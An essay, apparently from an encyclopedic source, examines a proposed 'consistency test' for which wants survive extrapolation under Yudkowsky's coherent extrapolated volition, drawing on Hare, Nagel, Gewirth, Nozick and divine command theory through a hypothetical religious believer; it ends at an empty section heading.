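# Consistency as a test for extrapolated preferences

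## Extrapolated preferences and the trouble with dogma

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after certain idealised changes, such as knowing more and having longer to think. The term comes from discussions of artificial intelligence, where some writers have proposed that a very capable AI should act on these wants, even where they differ from what people ask for today. The consistency test is a proposed way to tell which wants would survive the changes. Under this test, a want survives only if the person can accept the kind of reasoning behind it wherever that reasoning applies, and wants that rest on an authority's say-so are expected to drop out.

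The idea of judging a want by what a better-placed version of the person would think is older than AI. The LessWrong article on extrapolated volition lists its closest precedents as the "reflective equilibrium" of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit, and the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie a person's good to the advice of a fully informed self. The article also defends extrapolated volition as an account of what the word "right" means. The consistency test needs only the weaker claim that there is some fact about what a person would want after the changes, and some reason to care about that fact.

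### Two boxes and a diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he is asking knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, since he would be disappointed on opening it and wish he had chosen differently. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he wants the diamond and would have chosen B if he had known where it was.

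Extrapolation is supposed to find out what Fred wants, but it leaves open how far anyone may go in acting on the answer. The helper could tell him, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

The diamond is an easy case because the Fred who knows where it is differs so little from the Fred who doesn't. LessWrong describes harder cases. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation over time. This person lacks arguments, and no single fact would change their mind. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting out of the goodness of their heart. They would stop if they saw a printout of their own emotions, which shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

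In Yudkowsky's much more extreme version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer. The same education could produce different Freds on different runs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

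Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that extrapolates from Fred's present self to the informed one. It takes in knowledge about Fred and the world and outputs an interpretation of his volition. Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't guarantee that its interpretation is sound, since the term could also apply to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Whether the interpretation is sound therefore depends entirely on which changes the procedure makes to a person and why it makes them.

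### What the 2004 proposal says

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the extrapolated wants that people would largely agree on. He describes these as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

The diamond example illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. A man planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, with another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Growing up together is included because people form their views in company, so predicting what someone would conclude in isolation would be the wrong forecast.

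Becoming more the person one wishes to be is a stranger condition, and Yudkowsky gives a darker example of it. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. A standard Fred already held rules out the desire, without any change in the facts about Steve.

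A further clause generalizes that idea by requiring the procedure to count only the desires the person would want it to count. This part of the proposal is closest to the consistency test, since it applies a person's own standards to their desires.

Three rough quantities describe how well an extrapolation has gone. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas is spread.
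- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the present person. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation; at medium distance he would need long education and argument first; at long distance he would find the result blankly incomprehensible.

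Coherence, the word in the title, means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little muddle or spread and no strong opposition counters them. A weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one in 10%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than steering everyone towards something in particular, although Yudkowsky expressed second thoughts in the same paper about building such weightings into the starting design. He expected a fair amount of agreement, since he thought people often disagree because they have different facts, have reasoned badly, or are acting on impulses they would rather not have. But he allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

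In a 2008 remark that the wiki article *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. The word "does not indicate the idea that an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent". Where a person could settle in several different places, he wrote, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the choice alone.

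Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article setting out Yudkowsky's later view, shows what this might mean for one person. In its example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no consistent ranking fits. A helper could still offer all three at once and see which one the person takes, find out which the person enjoys most, or just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that answer varies widely with the wording of the explanation, the article recommends going back to one of the simpler methods.

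So CEV tolerates some inconsistency within a person. It gives muddled wants less weight but still counts them. The consistency test would exclude some wants altogether because of the reasoning behind them. That is a stronger claim, and it needs a separate argument because the word "coherent" in CEV does not justify it.

Yudkowsky never presented CEV as finished, and he warned in the 2004 paper that he might scrap it the following year. Arbital describes CEV as what one would ideally do with a superintelligence if one were very confident of aiming it at a complicated target, and as far too difficult for a first attempt. It recommends that the first such machine be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs, and treats CEV as a candidate for what people might agree in advance to do next. A 2023 note signed with Yudkowsky's initials accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection that, under one bargaining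 scheme for combining people's volitions, a small minority who truly wished to ruin things for everyone else could extort the rest. The note adds that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even with a long time to deliberate. CEV is therefore more an ideal to reason about than a plan to carry out, which is enough for the consistency test.

### Wants that lean on beliefs

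Fred's request for box A was easy to correct because it depended on his wanting the diamond and believing that it was in A. A derived want is one held because of another want and a belief. For example, someone may want to take an umbrella because they want to stay dry and believe that it will rain. A final want is held for its own sake, as when a woman wants to hear a certain song again and can give no reason except "because I want it".

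Derived wants depend on facts in a way that final wants do not. If the man sees a clear forecast, he leaves the umbrella at home, but no forecast is relevant to the desire for the song.

Extrapolation depends on an AI telling goals from beliefs, so that it can keep the goals and replace false beliefs with true ones. Loynd (2007), in a comment on an online discussion of the proposal, doubted that the two could be separated. Most human goals, Loynd argued, themselves contain beliefs and expectations, and removing these layer by layer eventually leaves raw biological drives. If so, correcting people's beliefs might eliminate nearly everything they care about.

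The worry is fair about how hard the line is to draw, but it seems weaker as an argument that there is nothing between the umbrella and the drives. A belief can explain how a want arose even if the want no longer depends on it. The woman may first have played the song because she believed her friends admired it, but she can learn that they never did and still like it just as much.

### Why dogma is a special difficulty

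Many preferences rest on false beliefs, habit, scripture or somebody's command. A father wants his daughter to marry within the faith because a holy book requires it. A teacher wants left-handed pupils to write with the right hand because that was the rule when he was at school. A powerful AI that acted on such preferences as they stand would make them very hard to undo, even for the people who hold them and might otherwise have changed their minds.

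Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have asked for glorious death in combat if they had programmed a superintelligence with their own values. Yudkowsky gives the more recent example of Americans in 1800, who would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. It would be odd if ours were the first generation with no such values to outgrow.

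Some of this is ordinary error that better information would correct. Dogma is harder to correct. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. The diagnosis works because Fred still wants a diamond and would be disappointed by an empty box. It would not work for someone who would obey a scripture whatever the results, because they are not obeying it for the sake of any result, and so no result would bewilder them.

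One remedy is to correct people's factual beliefs and see which preferences remain. This applies to many religious believers, who follow a text because they think it records the words of a being who knows what is good. Whether it does is a factual question, and extrapolation does not have to assume that the answer is no. Yudkowsky remarks that if some book really were the source of all goodness, his proposal would already cover that case, because better-informed people would come to accept the book. But correcting factual beliefs does not help with a person who considers the command sufficient reason by itself.

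At the other extreme, the AI's builders could rule out content directly, with a list of things it must never do on anyone's behalf. If the list is right, this is the surest protection. Yudkowsky refused to write one. A questioner, Christian Rovner, worried that an extrapolated majority might override rights he saw as inalienable, and Yudkowsky answered that if he dared to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thought that writing them in would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and stop it but not edit it.

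He supports the refusal with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew working on the same project. "Implement the Qur'an" is useless, because he would never take it. They need advice that would save someone from errors he cannot see, and that they could accept themselves. A list of forbidden contents fails that requirement whoever writes it, because the other side would reject it.

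Correcting the reasoning lies between these two, and the consistency test belongs here. It examines how a person came to want something, not what they want. It also requires more than "thought faster" does, because thinking faster doesn't change a person's rules of inference, and a faster dogmatist may only draw more conclusions from the same book. The method is attractive because it would remove dogmas without anyone having to list which beliefs are dogmas. It is much less clear that the method is as neutral as this suggests. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasoning well, and Yudkowsky concedes that even "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A believer who holds that obedience is the best use of reason could see a consistency test as another list of forbidden beliefs, written in a less obvious way.

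## How the consistency test works

Whether that believer has a fair complaint depends on what the test checks. Defenders of CEV sometimes predict that religious intolerance would not survive extrapolation because it is inconsistent, but this is hard to judge until someone says what the intolerance is inconsistent with. A man can spend his life punishing everyone his holy book tells him to punish without ever contradicting himself.

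The consistency test checks whether a person's reasons rely on a kind of reasoning that he would reject elsewhere. The steps below are reconstructed from an informal suggestion, and someone else might reconstruct them differently.

The test would come after the changes CEV already makes. Arbital's list of those changes includes perfect self-knowledge, which matters a lot here because the reasons people give are often not the ones that motivate them.

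### Five steps

1. List the person's wants.
2. For each want, ask why the person has it, and keep asking about each answer until they have nothing to add. The answers make up the chain of reasons.
3. Name the kind of reasoning at each link of the chain.
4. Find out whether the person accepts that kind of reasoning wherever it applies.
5. Drop every want that depends on a link they reject.

A woman wants to catch the 7.40 train so that she can be at work by nine. She wants to be on time to keep her job, and she wants the job because it pays for the flat her children live in. If someone asks why she wants her children to have a home, she can only answer that she does. That is a final want, and she arrived at the others by means-end reasoning, which is how any derived want arises.

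In practice, a want can have more than one chain supporting it. She may also like the 7.40 because it has a quiet carriage, and then she would still have some reason to catch it if she lost her job. In step 5, a want should therefore survive if the person accepts every link in at least one of its chains.

Branching matters for religious morality because people often want something both because of a command and for their own reasons. The essay *Fake Morality* points out that religious fundamentalists never ask what would stop people from eating pork if nobody feared hell. If fear of hell were people's only reason to obey, that question should sound as forceful as the same question about murder. It probably doesn't because people have other reasons to oppose murder. Most believers would still oppose murder without the command, but the rule about pork may have no other basis.

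Step 3 concerns how a person reasoned, regardless of how things turned out. Pacuit (2010), in the lecture slides *Rationality*, uses two cases that fit here to argue against the view that rational action is simply action that works. Bob checks three forecasts that all predict a fine day, leaves his umbrella at home and gets soaked in a freak storm. Charles consults a Ouija board instead of a forecast, happens to get the answer that he should take an umbrella, and stays dry. Bob would pass the consistency test despite getting soaked. Charles would fail it if he would refuse to rely on the board for another decision, such as choosing a surgeon.

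The hard part of step 3 is deciding how broadly to describe a kind of reasoning. Someone who obeys a holy book could be "doing what this book commands", "doing what a holy book commands" or "doing what an old text commands". The narrowest description covers only the case he already accepts, so he passes automatically. The broadest also covers obeying the tax codes of ancient empires, which nobody would accept, so nobody would pass. A description that is too broad can also make good reasoning fail, since "believing what people tell me" covers trusting a swindler as well as a competent doctor.

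The five steps don't specify the right breadth. A reasonable restriction is to let the person name any difference they think matters, as long as they also count it in other cases. If someone says their book is special because it is very old, they have to give some weight to other very old books. This helps, but someone still has to decide whether a proposed difference is real, and the test's result depends a good deal on that decision.

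In step 4, accepting a kind of reasoning has to mean that the reason counts for something wherever it turns up, even when other reasons outweigh it. It can't mean acting on the reason every time. A man who wants a cigarette "because I want it" may think this a poor reason to have one. If accepting the reason meant treating every want as decisive, he would have to reject "because I want it", and his harmless liking for jazz would fail the test along with his craving for cigarettes. He might instead say that the craving counts for nothing because he would rather not have it. Then his rule is really "because I want it and don't mind wanting it", which he can accept because it applies to jazz but not to cigarettes.

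However, the weaker standard also makes a believer's position easier to defend. If a want only has to count for something, he can claim the same for his book, and he then has to defend only the view that a command always adds some weight, rather than total obedience.

Two wants can also compete even when the reasoning behind them is consistent. For example, a father might want to finish his novel and be home at five every day, but not have time for both. Both wants pass the test, so it can't be used to decide which should give way.

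### What "the same kind of reasoning" could mean

The idea is that only wants backed by the same kind of reasoning as "because I want it" would survive the test. Readers can interpret this in at least three ways, and which wants the test removes depends on the interpretation.

Under what could be called the own-want reading, every chain of reasons must end in something the person wants for its own sake. A chain that ends in "because the book commands it" fails because that is not a want. A circular chain also fails, such as wanting fame in order to be admired and admiration in order to be famous.

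This reading is easy to apply, but it removes much more than dogma. Suppose a woman visits a dead friend's mother every month because she promised to. She doesn't enjoy the visits, and when asked why she keeps the promise, she says that a promise is a promise. Her chain of reasons ends in a duty, so this reading would remove the visits. A defender could save them by saying that deep down she wants to keep her promises. But then the believer can say that deep down he wants to obey his book, and it is hard to see what the own-want reading would remove.

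Under the all-instances reading, a rule that licenses one of a person's wants must be acceptable to that person in every case it covers. It doesn't matter where the chain ends. The promise passes easily, because the woman thinks that other people's promises bind them too, and that her own would bind her even if she had made them to someone she disliked. This reading is closest to the five steps as written.

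More cases of obedience may also pass the test than its supporters expect. An officer might follow orders because they are orders, and think soldiers in every army, including the enemy's, should do the same. He would pass because he accepts his rule in every instance, even though his chain of reasons doesn't end in anything he wants.

The universal reading varies the person instead of the case. If "because I want it" is a reason for me, it must be a reason for anyone. Someone who cites his own wants and ignores everybody else's treats himself as special, and he has to explain what makes him special. A believer has to imagine himself in other people's place, whereas on the all-instances reading he has to imagine other books and ask whether he would obey them.

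"A reason for anyone" has two meanings, however. Suppose two people both want the last mango in the shop. In the weaker sense, each person's want gives only that person a reason, so both have a reason to grab the mango and neither has a reason to hold back. In the stronger sense, each person's want gives everyone a reason, so both shoppers have to count the other's wish alongside their own. Even a complete egoist can consistently accept the weaker claim, by agreeing that everybody else should be an egoist too. Only the stronger claim requires him to take an interest in what other people want.

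### Universalizability

Philosophers have long worked on that gap under the name "universalizability", the requirement that a judgement about what one person should do must hold for anyone in the same circumstances. The British philosopher R. M. Hare made it central to *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He thought it was part of what "ought" means, so someone who says "I ought to do this" has to agree that anyone else in a similar situation ought to do it too, even if it would be done to him. The mere fact that he is one person rather than the other doesn't count as a difference between the situations.

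In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors may send their debtors to prison. B would like to lock A up. If B says that he ought to, he must also agree that C ought to lock him up. B doesn't want to go to prison and won't agree to that, so he cannot go on saying that he ought to imprison A. Hare admitted that a rare person, whom he called the fanatic, would accept prison for himself.

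The argument depends on the word "ought". If B says only "I want him in prison", he has committed himself to nothing about C. A want need not be universal. Someone who wants the window seat, for example, need not want everybody like him to have it. So Hare's requirement applies to wants only when someone offers them as a justification. But people often say "because I want it" when they have no justification and don't think they need one.

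The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to show that reasons themselves are universal in the stronger sense. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he started from the fact that each of us can view ourselves as one person among many. If my pain gives me a reason to stop it, then from that impersonal view there is a reason to stop somebody's pain, and that person could just as well be you. Someone who saw a reason only in his own case could not apply his practical judgements to himself when he thought of himself impersonally. Nagel compared this to solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind is real.

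Nagel later narrowed the claim. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to want him to reach the top. This is awkward for the universal reading, because the wants the test uses as its model seem more like wanting to climb a mountain than wanting a headache to stop. Someone who fancies a mango has a reason to buy one, but it isn't clear that anyone else has a reason to care whether they get it.

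Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, avoided the problem by leaving most wants out of the argument. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he began with the fact that anyone who acts has some purpose they think worth pursuing. To pursue any purpose, they need freedom and a basic level of well-being. They must therefore regard both as necessary goods and, Gewirth argued, claim a right to them. The only ground for the claim is that they are an agent with purposes. Everyone else who has purposes has the same ground, so anyone who makes the claim must, to be consistent, grant everyone else the same right.

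If this argument works, it protects heretics from prison whatever any scripture commands, and it doesn't require deciding how much a mango matters. The doubtful step is from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that these are different kinds of claim. I may need your help to finish my house without having any right to it. Without that step, everyone may know that everyone needs freedom, but there is no right to extend to others.

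### Six wants and a first run

A hypothetical example illustrates the readings. Tomas belongs to a religion with a holy book, and he has six wants. He wants to eat mangoes, he wants his daughter to flourish, and he wants to take the medicine his doctor recommends. He also wants his neighbours to observe a taboo against eating pork, and he wants the authorities to punish heretics. Finally, he wants to obey the book, which commands both the taboo and the punishment.

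His first two chains are short. He likes mangoes, and he cares about his daughter for her own sake. He would probably be offended if someone pressed him about his daughter.

The medicine example involves an authority. Tomas couldn't explain what the pills do. He takes them because he wants to be well and believes they will help, and he believes this because his doctor is usually right about such things. He treats her authority as evidence, so he would trust a pharmacist or a doctor of another faith on the same grounds, and he would stop trusting his own doctor if her patients kept getting worse. His chain of reasons includes her word but ends in his wish to be well.

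Tomas wants the taboo kept and the heretics punished because the book commands it. Asked why he wants to do what the book commands, he says "Because it is the book" and has nothing to add, so this is authority as ground. If he had said that he was afraid of hell, his reasons would have gone one step further, to his wish not to burn. As *Fake Morality* notes, a threat of hellfire only works on someone who already dislikes the idea of hellfire. His obedience would then be a derived want, as open to correction as Fred's request for box A. But this Tomas isn't afraid of hell and doesn't think that the book's author knows best, so his obedience is not a derived want.

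A strict first run takes him at his word and gives the following results.

| Want | Own-want reading | All-instances reading | Universal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating mangoes | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| His daughter's flourishing | Survives | Survives | Survives, though other people's children may count equally |
| Medicine on the doctor's word | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Neighbours keeping the taboo | Drops | Drops | Survives, unless the neighbours' wants give Tomas reasons too |
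| Punishing heretics | Drops | Drops | Drops, unless he would accept the punishment himself |
| Obeying the book | Drops | Drops | Survives |

The own-want and all-instances readings both keep the mangoes, the daughter and the medicine and remove obedience, the taboo and the punishment, which is the result that supporters of the test hope for. On the own-want reading, obedience fails because "it is the book" is not something Tomas wants. On the all-instances reading, it fails because he would not obey a rival book that made the same demands, and the only difference he can name is that the rival book isn't his. The taboo and the punishment then fail on both readings because only obedience supports them. The own-want result depends on his last answer and would change if he said that he simply wants to obey.

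The universal reading gives different results. Tomas thinks everyone, including himself, has a reason to obey the book, so his want survives when we vary the person. The taboo also passes the weaker version, since he gave up pork years ago and loses nothing by agreeing that everybody should. On the stronger version, he must count his neighbours' wish to eat pork as a reason for him. Even then, he would weigh their wish against his own, and whether his would lose depends on how much weight each has.

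Imagining himself in other people's place has some effect on Tomas's view of punishing heretics. He has to consider a world in which he has come to doubt the book, and ask whether the authorities should punish him for it. Most people would say no. But this answer concerns only punishment and doesn't change his own obedience to the book. That seems to me a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to use the prestige of Hare or Nagel to support the consistency test. Their arguments are about how we treat other people, whereas removing the book depends on the all-instances reading, and so on how broadly someone has described the kind of reasoning.

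Tomas's daughter raises a different problem. If everyone's wants give everyone reasons, then the wants of the other parents on the street count just as much as his. He can still want her to flourish, but he has no grounds for putting her wants ahead of those of the child next door. Many parents would take that as an argument against the stronger version, and I doubt that a test that challenged love for one's children would attract much support.

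### Nozick's rules for rational preferences

In economics and decision theory, consistency usually means something much less demanding, and Tomas would meet that standard. Pacuit lists the standard conditions. Given any two options x and y, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and never strictly prefers both x to y and y to x. The person also regards every option as at least as good as itself. Finally, preferences are transitive, so someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z.

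If someone's ranking of a finite number of options is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it, with higher numbers for the options they prefer. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if someone prefers x to y and y to z, then 3, 2 and 1 represent this as well as 1000, 99 and 1 do.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as a series of actions that brings you back to where you started with less money. Someone with circular tastes in pizza might start with mushrooms and pay a cent to swap them for pineapple, which they prefer. They pay another cent to swap the pineapple for onions, and a third to swap the onions for mushrooms. They now have the same pizza they started with and three cents less.

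Tomas is a zealot, but that alone does not make his preferences inconsistent. He may prefer punishing a heretic to eating a mango, and eating a mango to letting the heretic go free. Assigning those outcomes the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fits his ranking. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the general point that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger.

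In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the American philosopher Robert Nozick set a more demanding standard, proposing 23 rules for rational preferences. Pacuit restates several of them. They are a useful comparison because only some of them are about consistency.

One consistency rule forbids wanting something while also wanting not to want it. Nozick says that such a person lacks "rational integration". It counts as a consistency rule because it concerns a conflict between a person's own desires, and it applies to a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes. But it doesn't imply that he should lose the craving, since he could also resolve the conflict by accepting his desire to smoke.

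Another rule concerns preferences that someone holds for no reason. If a person prefers x to y, they must either be willing to switch to preferring y for a small gain, have a reason to prefer x, or have a reason to prefer having that preference. This requires more than consistency, because a person can prefer x for no reason and refuse to switch without contradicting themselves.

Nozick's rule also accepts "because I want it" less readily than the consistency test does. Tomas would probably agree to like pears better than mangoes if he were offered enough, so the rule doesn't require a reason for his taste in fruit. He would not agree to stop preferring his daughter's happiness to her misery for any sum, so the rule requires a reason for that preference. He could offer one, perhaps that loving her makes his own life better, but it would be odd to need one. Meanwhile, his obedience to the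 book passes, at least as the rule stands, because he has a reason for it and the rule doesn't specify what sort of reason is good enough.

The rule that comes closest to dealing with dogma requires a person's desires to be in equilibrium with their beliefs about what caused those desires. If someone's dislike of a neighbouring people fades when they learn that it came only from wartime propaganda, the dislike was out of equilibrium. Tomas already knows that he obeys the book because his parents brought him up to, so if he is content with that, the rule does not change his desire to obey. The rule also goes beyond consistency, because a desire can have an embarrassing origin without contradicting anything else the person thinks.

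Nozick also rules out desires that a person knows are impossible to fulfil, and goals they know they have no feasible way to reach, however long they take. The rule about goals is close to consistency, because adopting a goal normally involves intending to reach it. The rule about desires goes beyond consistency. A widow can wish her husband were still alive while knowing that he is dead, and it would be strange to extrapolate her preferences by removing that wish.

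Two other rules have little to do with contradiction. Nozick requires some of a person's goals to be stable, although someone who adopted new goals every month could still be consistent on any given day. He also holds that it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, because a person must be alive to make rational decisions. This second rule is close to a judgement about which preferences are acceptable.

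Tomas, who wants heretics punished, could satisfy all of the rules described here. He has a reason for this desire and doesn't wish to be rid of it. Punishing heretics is possible, he has wanted it for decades, and he knows where the desire came from. To remove the desire, the consistency test would also have to ban certain kinds of reasons.

Nozick held that all theories of rationality accept means-end reasoning and that it needs no defence, while any theory that goes further needs justification. By that standard, Tomas's reasons for taking his medicine are acceptable as they stand. Anyone who argues that he should stop obeying the book must still show what is wrong with treating a command as a reason in itself.

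## Why appeals to authority are expected to fail

Supporters of the consistency test could meet that demand by arguing that people who obey a book confuse obedience with trust, that these people would not obey a rival book in the same way, that a command needs a reason behind it, or that the obedience rests on a factual mistake. Each argument could remove some of Tomas's wants, though not always the ones supporters most hope to remove.

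### Trust and obedience

Tomas takes his pills and avoids pork on someone else's authority, but only the pills help him get something he already wants. If the doctor told him she had misread his chart, he would stop taking the pills.

*Because Baha'u'llah said so* (Abizadeh, 1995) criticises Bahá'ís who settle moral questions by citing Bahá'u'lláh, the founder of their religion. The citation may give a believer a good reason to think that something is wrong without explaining why it is wrong, just as a student may have good grounds for accepting a theorem without knowing the proof. Abizadeh thinks the citation seems conclusive because people confuse a reason for believing in a rule with the reason behind the rule.

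If he is right, authority as ground gets much of its appeal from authority as evidence. Most believers would probably say they obey because their book's author knows best. If they couldn't give that reason, their obedience would look much odder. Tomas, for example, would find it absurd to keep taking the wrong pills "because she is the doctor".

The best reply is that some commands give people reasons without being evidence of anything. A footballer leaves the pitch when the referee sends him off, even if every replay shows that he never touched the other player. Abizadeh's example is a Local Spiritual Assembly, the council of a local Bahá'í community. A member weighs the reasons and decides to do one thing, but the Assembly commands another. On one view of legitimate authority, the command replaces all the reasons he was weighing, so he should obey, though he may still believe the Assembly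 is wrong.

So supporters of the test can't treat every legitimate authority as a kind of expert. But the footballer can explain why he obeys a mistaken referee. He wants to play, and a match would fall apart if players could overrule the referee. A council member could say something similar about a community's need to settle its disputes. Both can give a further reason for obeying the command, whereas Tomas gives no reason beyond the book. The comparison helps him only if he can explain what purpose his obedience serves.

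### Rival books

Suppose Tomas's neighbour Irena has a holy book that commands everyone to eat pork at midwinter. Tomas can't obey both books. His obedience to his own book failed the all-instances reading because the only difference he could name was that the other book wasn't his. A more thoughtful Tomas might find a better answer.

He could offer evidence, such as that his book predicted a flood or that its laws have made people kinder. Then he is treating the book as a source of information, and he has to check the record of Irena's book too. He could say "I simply want to obey this one", which would make obedience a final want like his wish for mangoes. Or he could point to the passage in his book stating that it is the only true one, but Irena's book has a passage like that too.

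Supporters conclude that Tomas must appeal to either evidence or preference. A believer can reply that loyalty is neither. A man looks after his own mother and leaves an equally deserving neighbor to her own children, and nobody asks him to prove that his mother is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism*, the philosopher Robert Adams holds that obligations arise within relationships, when one party actually makes a demand on the other. Tomas could say that his God has made demands on him and Irena's has not.

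This is a decent answer, and it may justify Tomas's own decision not to eat pork. But the man with the mother also thinks that other people should look after their mothers. If Tomas must obey his book because it is the book of his people, then Irena must obey hers. Tomas then has no grounds for wanting her to give up pork, let alone for wanting the authorities to punish her.

To recover those wants, Tomas would have to claim that his God has authority over everyone, including people who have never heard of that God. That is a claim about the world, so he would need evidence for it. The argument from rival books is therefore much more effective against what Tomas wants other people to do than against what he wants to do himself.

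### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The modern version usually concerns one God and his commands. Does God forbid murder because it is wrong, or is it wrong because God forbids it?

If God forbids murder because it is wrong, then something else makes it wrong, and the command is only evidence that it is wrong. If murder is wrong only because God forbids it, God seems to have had no reason to forbid it rather than require it. It would also be hard to praise God for being good, since he would only be meeting a standard he set himself.

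Divine command theorists, who hold that morality depends on God's commands, have an answer to this. Adams and two other philosophers, Philip Quinn and William Alston, came to apply the theory only to obligation. On their view, what is kind or just doesn't depend on any command. God can therefore forbid murder because it is cruel, and can be good by being just and benevolent. But people have no moral obligation to avoid murder until God forbids it.

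In the later version of his theory, Adams identified being wrong with being contrary to the commands of a loving God, much as chemists identify water with H2O. People could talk about water before they knew any chemistry. In the same way, an atheist can understand the word "wrong" and disagree with a believer about what is wrong.

Even this version leaves God some choices that reasons don't settle. A loving God might have a reason to give people a shared discipline about food, but no decisive reason to forbid pork rather than shellfish. The duty to avoid pork would then be partly arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats this as a minor worry, because people's duties already depend on accidents of their relationships and circumstances. For example, a man owes special care to the woman who happens to be his mother.

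The replies become more strained as the theory makes more depend on God's will. If all of morality depends on it, a defender can still say that God is good to us and commands out of love. But if every reason for action does too, then so does even the idea of what is good for us. God's goodness would then have to mean something like fullness of being, and it is hard to see why that would give anyone a duty.

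The narrower theory has a different weakness. If justice and kindness don't need a command, it isn't obvious why obligation does. Adams answers that obligations come from demands, but only demands from an authority create them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority's command gives people a reason to act and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against acting. If people can have such reasons without a command, the command seems unnecessary. A defender could reply that an obligation requires someone entitled to hold people to it, and that only God has that standing over everyone. But God could hold people to rules without having created those rules.

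None of this shows that a believer like Adams is inconsistent. Adams concedes that his theory is plausible only if God is benevolent and just. Someone who accepts it obeys because the command comes from a loving God, and he can explain why love and justice matter to him. His rule also lets him refuse a rival god who commands cruelty, so he should pass the test on the all-instances reading.

In return, he has to take seriously any sign that a command is unloving. If Tomas held this view, he could want the authorities to punish heretics only as long as he believed a loving God had ordered it. He might not believe that if he knew more.

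Abizadeh asks believers to justify particular rules even if God's will is the foundation of ethics as a whole. The Bahá'í writings, for example, forbid mind-altering substances but also give reasons, such as the effects on the soul and moral responsibility. Those reasons would be superfluous if the prohibition were enough. A believer should therefore be able to defend each rule from the rest of the religion's ethics.

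Only men may serve on the Universal House of Justice, the highest council of the Bahá'í religion. Many Bahá'ís find this rule hard to defend because it appears to contradict their other principles. But 'Abdu'l-Bahá, Bahá'u'lláh's son and successor, said that the reason for it would become apparent in the future. Someone who trusts him can conclude that the rule must be consistent with those principles, and can keep it without being able to explain how. Trust in an authority can lead people to keep a rule for a very long time despite an apparent inconsistency.

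### When the premise is false

That trust depends on beliefs, some of which may be false. Suppose a believer wants heretics punished because he thinks a prophet wrote the verse demanding it. If a historian convinces him that a forger added the verse three centuries later, he has no more reason to want the punishment than Fred had to ask for box A.

This argument doesn't require a believer who loses his faith to give up the principle that people ought to obey God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even an atheist can accept that principle. Similarly, privates ought to obey lieutenants even if a mix-up over promotions has left the army without any. The former believer could keep his view of what a God would deserve and still lose every want that depended on God's commands, because he would no longer believe there was anyone to give them.

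Tomas doesn't care whether the author was wise, so the historian can do little more than show him that the verse doesn't belong in the book.

Habit causes a further problem, because a want can outlast the belief that produced it. A man who stops believing in a religion that forbids pork may still feel queasy at the thought of eating it. He no longer has a false belief to correct, so his aversion looks much like an ordinary dislike of mushrooms. Anyone who wants to call it a mistake needs a way to criticise wants that don't depend on current beliefs.

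### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

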